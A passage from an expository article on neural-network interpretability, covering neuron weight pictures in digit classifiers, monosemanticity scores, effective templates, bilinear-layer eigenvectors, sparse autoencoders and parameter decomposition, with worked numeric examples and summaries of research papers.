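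They chose neurons in this layer at random and used optimisation to produce an image that strongly activates each one. The images for the narrow network looked more like digits, while those for the wide network were not interpretable. They had wondered whether a small group of neurons in the wide layer would still resemble those in the narrow one, but found no sign of this.

The wide layer as a whole was easier to interpret than its individual neurons. Gilboa and Gur-Ari arranged all the training images on a flat map, placing images that produced similar activity close together, and divided it into a 15 by 15 grid. They averaged the activity in each square and generated an image that would produce a similar pattern. The wide network's map had separate regions for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar. The narrow network's map had none of these regions, although the network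 classified digits just as well.

A simple explanation is that 20 neurons have to carry everything that the output layer needs, so each of them must carry a good share. With 2,048 neurons, the share of each can be a hundred times smaller, and the layer has room for details that don't affect the answer. In a related test, Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained fully connected networks to tell how far a digit had moved sideways, then froze them and trained a new output layer to name the digit. The networks recognised the shifts about equally well at all widths, but the wider ones were much better at naming the digits. (The narrower networks were also deeper, to keep the number of weights about the same, so width wasn't the only difference.)

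Lazy training could also make the neurons of a very wide network hard to interpret. Gilboa and Gur-Ari note that the learned information could still be clear in the few directions that the output layer uses. With ten digits, there are at most ten such directions, however many neurons the layer has.

When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons and simplified the layers after it, the number of detectors and the number of different concepts both rose. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added no significant number of new concepts. This result and Gilboa and Gur-Ari's can both hold, because Bau and colleagues counted all the detectors in a layer, and that total can rise while the typical neuron, which Gilboa and Gur-Ari looked at, becomes harder to read.

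The width result doesn't directly apply to first-layer weight pictures, because Gilboa and Gur-Ari's neurons received inputs that several convolutional layers had already processed. Optimising an image to excite a first-layer neuron would add little to its weight picture, since the image of a given length that excites the neuron most is the positive part of that picture. Sanderson's network has only 16 first-layer neurons, and their pictures are still blobs. A narrow layer therefore doesn't guarantee recognisable pictures, though its neurons could respond more selectively than those of a wide layer.

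### Neurons that specialise

All the evidence for readable neurons described so far comes from convolutional networks. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) found selective neurons in the first layer of ordinary fully connected networks. They used artificial data in which they knew what each neuron ought to detect.

Each input was a list of 60 numbers and belonged to one of 25 clusters. In cluster c, the c-th number was close to 1 and the rest of the first 25 were close to 0. The next 25 numbers varied widely, but only one of them determined the correct output, a different one for each cluster. The last ten numbers were irrelevant. So the network had to work out which cluster an input belonged to and use the right number for that cluster. It had one layer of 4,096 neurons, and the training data didn't include the cluster labels.

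Abedsoltan and colleagues used two scores, one for a neuron's weights and one for its responses. The specialisation score is the share of the weight vector's length that lies along the two numbers that matter for one cluster:

S = √(w_c² + w_{25+c}²) / ‖w‖,

taking the cluster for which this is largest. They called a neuron specialised if S was at least 0.9, which requires 81% of the squared length to be in just two of the 60 weights. For a random weight vector, any given pair holds about 3%.

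The monosemanticity score, M, is a neuron's average squared activity on its own cluster divided by the sum of its average squared activities on each of the 25 clusters. A neuron scores 0.04 if it responds equally to all clusters and 1 if it responds only to its own.

A neuron can score perfectly on S and badly on M. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 on each of its cluster's two numbers and no bias has an S of 1. But its M is only about 0.14, because the second number is often large in other clusters too, so the neuron responds to all of them. Raising the first weight to 3 and setting the bias to −3 keeps S at 1 and raises M to about 0.98. These two changes roughly cancel in the neuron's own cluster, while in other clusters the bias keeps the neuron off almost all the time.

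The results below are averaged over three training runs. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Active neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the layer's total importance to the output.

| | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons, out of 4,096 | 3,879 | 431 |
| Specialised, as a share of active neurons | 15.7% | 77.7% |
| M above ½, as a share of specialised neurons | 65.7% | 45.7% |
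| Both, as a share of active neurons | about 10% | about 36% |

The high percentages for GELU are calculated from far fewer active neurons. The ReLU network had about 400 neurons that were specialised and responded mainly to their own cluster, while the GELU network had about 150. Even so, more than four fifths of the active ReLU neurons weren't specialised. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the weight directions, almost no neurons passed the threshold, so chance doesn't explain the specialised ones.

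In this first experiment, each relevant pattern was a single input number, which could have made specialisation unusually easy. A second experiment used 50 clusters with overlapping patterns, each a mixture of many input numbers. The share of specialised ReLU neurons rose to 22.2%, and 99.5% of these responded mainly to their own cluster.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that neurons specialise. If the initial weights are small enough, then from almost every random start, each neuron's weights turn towards the patterns of a single cluster early in training. The neuron's initial direction alone determines which cluster, and all are equally likely, so a layer needs enough neurons to cover every cluster by chance. By their bound, K·log(K/η) neurons are enough to cover K clusters with probability 1 − η, which is 53 neurons for ten clusters and a probability of 95%.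 The theorem is about the direction of the weights and doesn't guarantee that neurons respond only to their own cluster.

So fully connected layers can learn selective neurons without local filters, dropout or any other special method to encourage them. Whether they do so on digits is less clear. The clusters in these experiments were well separated, while handwritten digits overlap and vary continuously. The artificial task also rewards specialisation in a way that digit classification may not. Each cluster had its own rule for the output, and a network that mixed up the clusters would apply the wrong one. In digit classification, every 7 has the same correct answer, so the network doesn't need to compute anything more once it has recognised a 7.

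Specialised neurons in a digit network might not have recognisable weight pictures either. S measures only whether the weights point towards one cluster's patterns, and those patterns could be blurred mixtures of whole digits. Leftover initial noise would also lower the score. In the noisy neuron constructed earlier, the learned part is about 65% as long as the whole weight vector, so the neuron would score below the 0.9 threshold even if its learned part matched a single cluster perfectly.

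M is easier to transfer because it depends only on responses. If the clusters are the ten digits, a neuron that responds equally to all of them scores 0.1, and a perfect detector of a stroke that five digits share scores only 0.2. Stroke detectors would score high only if the clusters were groups of images with the same stroke. M uses squared activity, so it also works for rotated outputs, which can be negative. One could therefore compare neurons with other directions, without judging pictures by eye, by computing M for every neuron in a digit network's first layer and for random rotations of that layer.

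## Reading the layer as a whole

The output layer of a digit network scores each digit by multiplying every neuron's activity by an outgoing weight and adding the results, so the score depends on a weighted sum of the neurons' weight pictures. Drawn as an image, this sum can be much clearer than any of the individual pictures.

### The effective template

In a network with one middle layer of ReLU neurons, the output for a given digit is

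y = a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c,

where aⱼ is neuron j's outgoing weight to that output and c is the output's bias. For any one image, only the active neurons contribute, and ReLU doesn't change their pre-activations, so

y = (sum of aⱼwⱼ over the active neurons)·x + a constant.

The sum in brackets has one number per pixel. It is the effective template for that image and digit, and the network scores the image exactly as a linear classifier with those weights would.

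Here are three neurons with speckled pictures, no biases, and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −1:

```
neuron A         neuron B         neuron C
 2  -1   1       -2   3   1       -1   1   1
 3  -2   1       -1  -1   2        2  -3   3
 0   1  -2        1  -3   0        2  -1  -1
```

A bar of ink along the top row gives pre-activations of 2, 2 and 1. All three neurons are on, so the template is A + B − C. A bar down the left column gives 5, −2 and 3. Neuron B is off, and the template is A − C:

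```
top bar          left bar
 1   1   1        3  -2   0
 0   0   0        1   1  -2
-1  -1  -1       -2   2  -1
```

The first template clearly responds to ink at the top and no ink at the bottom, but none of the three neurons does. The second template is as speckled as the neurons' weights.

These numbers were chosen to cancel, but training produces a similar effect. With a single yes-or-no output, training adds roughly aⱼ times a shared pattern to each neuron's weights, and the template multiplies this by aⱼ again. Since aⱼ² is never negative, the learned parts of the active neurons add up, while their initial noise mostly cancels. In the noisy neuron from earlier, the learned part was 0.018 per pixel and the noise 0.021. If 100 such neurons are active with outgoing weights of 1 or −1, the learned parts add up to 1.8 and the noise typically to only 0.21. With 8 active neurons, the learned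 part is still 2.4 times the noise. The gain is smaller in a network with ten outputs, because each neuron has also learned patterns for other digits.

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the template changes when a neuron switches on or off. Sixteen neurons allow up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of on and off, each with its own ten templates, so no single image describes the whole network.

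The idea extends to deeper networks, where the template is the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) shows that this description is exact for ReLU networks but only approximate for networks with smooth functions, like the sigmoids in Sanderson's. Balestriero and Baraniuk drew templates for convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on small colour photographs. Some resembled the object in the image or its negative, but they concede that templates can look "rather incoherent" while still matching the image well. A convolutional network trained without biases, which classifies by its templates alone, got 99.4% of test digits right.

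A template that looks like an 8 may just be a copy of one particular training image, so it doesn't necessarily show that the network has learned strokes. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that if a network were flexible enough to have any template for any training image, the best template for the correct digit would be a multiple of that image. On MNIST, larger networks came closer to the pattern the theorem predicts.

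### Replacing ReLU with multiplication

The effective template changes from image to image because of ReLU. In a bilinear layer, each neuron instead has two weight pictures, w and v, and outputs the product (w·x)(v·x). For the whole layer this is (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Without biases, a digit's score is then a weighted sum of products of two pixel values, which one can write as

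score = xᵀQx,

where Q is a table with one entry for every pair of pixels. This is called a quadratic form. Q is the same for every image.

Q can be taken apart into eigenvectors, which are directions that it only stretches: Qv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Because x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, one can always make Q symmetric by splitting each pair's weight equally between its two entries. A symmetric table has perpendicular eigenvectors, and the score becomes

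score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … .

Take two pixels and one neuron with w = (2, 1) and v = (1, 2). Its output is

(2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂) = 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂²,

so Q has 2 in both diagonal entries and 2.5 in the other two. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−0.5, 0.5). The eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5, and the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). When both pixels are inked, the score is 9, all of it from the first eigenvector. When only the first is inked, the first eigenvector contributes 2.25 and the second −0.25, which makes 2. Dropping the second eigenvector would hardly change either score. So the neuron mainly measures the total ink in the two pixels, which is not obvious from w or v.

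An eigenvector for digits has 784 entries and can be drawn like a weight picture. Since the score squares v·x, reversing all the signs in the picture doesn't change it. An image scores highly on an eigenvector if its ink falls mainly on the positive regions or mainly on the negative ones. If the ink covers both, their contributions to v·x cancel.

### The eigenvectors of a digit classifier

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) did this for a network with one bilinear layer trained on MNIST. The most important eigenvectors for each digit resembled either the whole digit or a curve specific to it. For the digit 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two detected the bottom of the 5. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues were harder to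 read, but they generally detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right.

When Pearce and colleagues trained the same network five times, the top eigenvectors also came out similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs. Two random directions among 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.04. Leftover initial noise differs from run to run, so it can't make up much of these eigenvectors.

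Few of the eigenvectors matter for accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Each set of eigenvectors belongs to one digit, so it doesn't show which strokes several digits share. To look for shared patterns, Pearce and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to all ten tables together. The strongest direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. They found the results no easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for separate digits.

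Reading eigenvectors one at a time can be misleading, as with neurons. The three images that most strongly activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect this response to be cancelled by a negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle. Another eigenvector for 1 was also polysemantic, with 1s of one slant in its positive regions and 1s of another slant in its negative regions.

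### Adding noise to the images

Without a countermeasure, a bilinear layer's eigenvectors put large weights on isolated pixels near the edge, much like the speckle in Krotov and Hopfield's weight pictures. These pixels affected the network's answers. Pearce and colleagues made a faint mask from one eigenvector, using only edge pixels that have ink in fewer than 1% of images. The network misclassified many more test digits with this mask added than with a shuffled version of it.

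The artefacts faded when the researchers added fresh Gaussian noise to every training image. For a linear neuron with squared error, the reason is easy to derive. Suppose every pixel receives independent noise n with a standard deviation of s. The average error is then

average of (w·(x + n) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + s²‖w‖².

The noise acts as a penalty on the length of the weight vector. A weight at a rarely inked pixel costs as much as any other weight of that size, but it helps with only a few images. If one fits each pixel's weight separately, the noise shrinks it to a fraction m/(m + s²) of its old value, where m is the average squared ink at that pixel. With s = 0.15:

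| Pixel | Average squared ink, m | Weight that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inked in half the images | 0.5 | 96% |
| Half-strength ink in 1% of images | 0.0025 | 10% |
| Always blank | 0 | 0% |

Input noise also shrinks initial weights that plain gradient descent would leave unchanged. It gives nonzero values to pixels that are blank in every image, so each of their weights is multiplied on average by 1 − ηs² per step, as under weight decay with λ = s². At η = 0.1 and s = 0.15, about 1% of the initial weight would remain after 2,000 steps, or just over two passes through MNIST in batches of 64.

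In a ReLU network, the noise reaches an output through the effective template, so the penalty applies mainly to the template's length. Speckle could therefore persist longer in single neurons than in their sum.

The pictures can be made cleaner without lowering accuracy. When Pearce and colleagues added noise to the inputs of every layer, the pictures became cleaner and accuracy rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay as well cleaned the pictures further and brought accuracy back to about its original level.

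Other common techniques had less effect. Shifting or rotating the training images made the pictures smoother but left smeared artefacts near the edge. Dropout changed little, even when it switched off more than half the neurons, whereas Hinton and colleagues found that it made their pictures look much more like strokes. The difference may arise because dropout mainly changes how the computation is divided among the neurons, and eigenvectors don't depend on that division.

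### Recovering a rule from the weights

A harder test is whether the pictures reveal a rule that someone has hidden in the labels. Pearce and colleagues took such a rule from a public interpretability challenge, in which a network sorted MNIST images into two groups. An image belonged to the first group if it closely resembled one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that 1. Others had already worked out this rule, but they needed several methods, the original images and a hint.

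The eigenvector method doesn't work on the challenge's own network, so the researchers trained a bilinear network on the same task. The difference between its two outputs had a single large positive eigenvalue. The corresponding eigenvector showed the target 1 in positive weights on a negative background and was enough to perform the task. The remaining eigenvectors seemed to fit chance details of the training images, and they disappeared with more regularisation.

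The rule could be read from the weights alone, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. The rule also suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because the squared term λ(v·x)² is large for both a pattern and its negative.

### What this says about ordinary networks

These results come from a network that has no ReLU and has an extra layer, a linear embedding that mixes the pixels into a new list of numbers before the bilinear layer. The eigenvectors are combinations of those numbers, so Pearce and colleagues draw each one by mapping it back to pixels through the embedding weights. The resulting picture is exactly the pattern that the network compares with the image, but two eigenvectors that are perpendicular after the embedding may overlap as pictures. The claim that the pictures show strokes still rests on visual judgement.

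Changing the architecture can reduce accuracy somewhat on harder images. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stacked three bilinear layers and trained them on photographs of house numbers. The network got 85.4% right, compared with 87.3% for a similar ReLU network and 23% for a linear classifier. They could discard about 70% of its internal dimensions without losing accuracy, and the pictures for the remaining dimensions included rough digits and local edge detectors.

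One can also leave the ReLU network as it is and approximate it. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, trained an ordinary network with one middle layer of ReLU neurons on MNIST and calculated the linear and quadratic functions that best match its outputs. If the inputs follow a single bell-curve distribution, their formula for the linear function reduces to the template

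a₁p₁w₁ + a₂p₂w₂ + … ,

where pⱼ is the share of inputs for which neuron j is on. This is the effective template averaged over all inputs. For the three speckled neurons above, with inputs centred on zero, each p is one half and the average template is half of A + B − C, which is the clean picture.

For digits, they assumed that the images of each class follow their own bell-curve distribution. The quadratic function explained over 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, so its eigenvectors, drawn as pictures, describe an ordinary ReLU network fairly well. The pictures for the digit 3 started as noise and gradually became a recognisable 3. They were clearest after about 4,000 to 16,000 training steps, or roughly 4 to 17 passes through the data. Later, the network began to overfit and artefacts appeared in the pictures.

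Belrose and Rigg also checked that the network uses these patterns. The linear function has one template per digit, so its templates span at most ten directions in the 784-dimensional input space. Removing the four strongest directions from the test images cut the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten left it close to guessing, though a person could still read the digits easily.

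This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary fully connected digit network has readable structure even if its neurons look like noise. But the readable patterns are mostly whole digits. A template for the digit 3 shows what the network as a whole uses as evidence for a 3, but not that any part of it detects a stroke.

### Sparse autoencoders

Effective templates and eigenvectors both start from the outputs. A sparse autoencoder looks for features in the activity of the middle layer itself, without reference to the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as a pair of functions trained on recorded activities. The encoder turns the list of neuron activities h into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder rebuilds h from z:

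h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … .

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer and a candidate feature, and zᵢ is how strongly it is present. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on z, often λ times the sum of its entries.

In the earlier example of superposition, with three features in two neurons, feature C activates both neurons, so h = (1, 1). The autoencoder could reconstruct this as A plus B, with z-values of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 2λ. If it has a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one z-value of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ. Training with the penalty therefore favours giving C its own direction.

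Such a direction has no fixed weight picture, because it combines activities that have already passed through ReLU. Its effective template for any one image is the sum of the active neurons' pictures, weighted by the entries of dᵢ, and this changes from image to image. Pearce and colleagues criticize these methods more broadly for describing which features are present, but not how the weights produce them or what effect they have later.

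The directions might also reflect the images more than the network. *SplInterp* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on MNIST pixels, without a classifier. An autoencoder trained on a classifier's first layer could find strokes because the digits contain strokes and the layer passes them on. Even an untrained layer would pass on strokes to some extent.

Comparisons with random networks give this worry some weight. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores often fail to separate autoencoders trained on real language models from those trained on models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) instead fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial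 data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the features, though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activities.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that the directions also vary with the autoencoder's own random starting values. Features that appear in only one run are often interpretable, so no single run gives a complete list. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) found that the individual directions of a quadratic autoencoder also differed between runs, but together they covered a stable part of the space.

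*SALVE* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applied them to each channel's activity and to its contribution to an image classifier's output. In a digit network with one middle layer, a neuron's contribution is its activity times its outgoing weight. Training the autoencoder on contributions would keep it from describing strokes that the classifier ignores.

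### Splitting up the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition aims to explain the weights directly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version of it and mentions two precursors from 2021, which split the weights of image classifiers into factors and drew the factors.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

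W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

much as a singular value decomposition does. But the input patterns v need not be perpendicular, there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and the method chooses them by their effect on the network's output. It trains them to meet three conditions:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- For each input, a small helper network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1. Multiplying each piece by a random number between its g and 1 must leave the output nearly unchanged.
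- The importances are as small as possible.

So for any image, most pieces should be removable in any combination. In a digit network, this could separate learned patterns from leftover noise. A piece whose input pattern covers only pixels that are always blank never responds to a digit, so it can be removed for every image. The corner speckle would end up in pieces with zero importance, and the patterns in the other pieces could be drawn without it.

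The method recovered the known mechanisms in small artificial networks, including one that stores five features in two dimensions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a language model with 67 million parameters. The new version tests the pieces against the most damaging removals it can find instead of random ones. The researchers report that the pieces were about as interpretable as the features from activity-based methods, and they used the pieces to edit the model by hand.

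The assumption that each input needs only a few pieces may not suit digits. A reader commenting on *paper stochastic parameter decomposition* objects that for a linear layer, the method can return the whole layer as a single piece. The ReLU after a digit network's first layer helps, because it can erase the effects of pieces that an image doesn't need. But the essay *making sense of parameter space decomposition* raises a related problem that ReLU doesn't solve, using line detectors in image models as an example. If nearly every image uses the same detectors, the method can never remove them, so it can't tell them apart.
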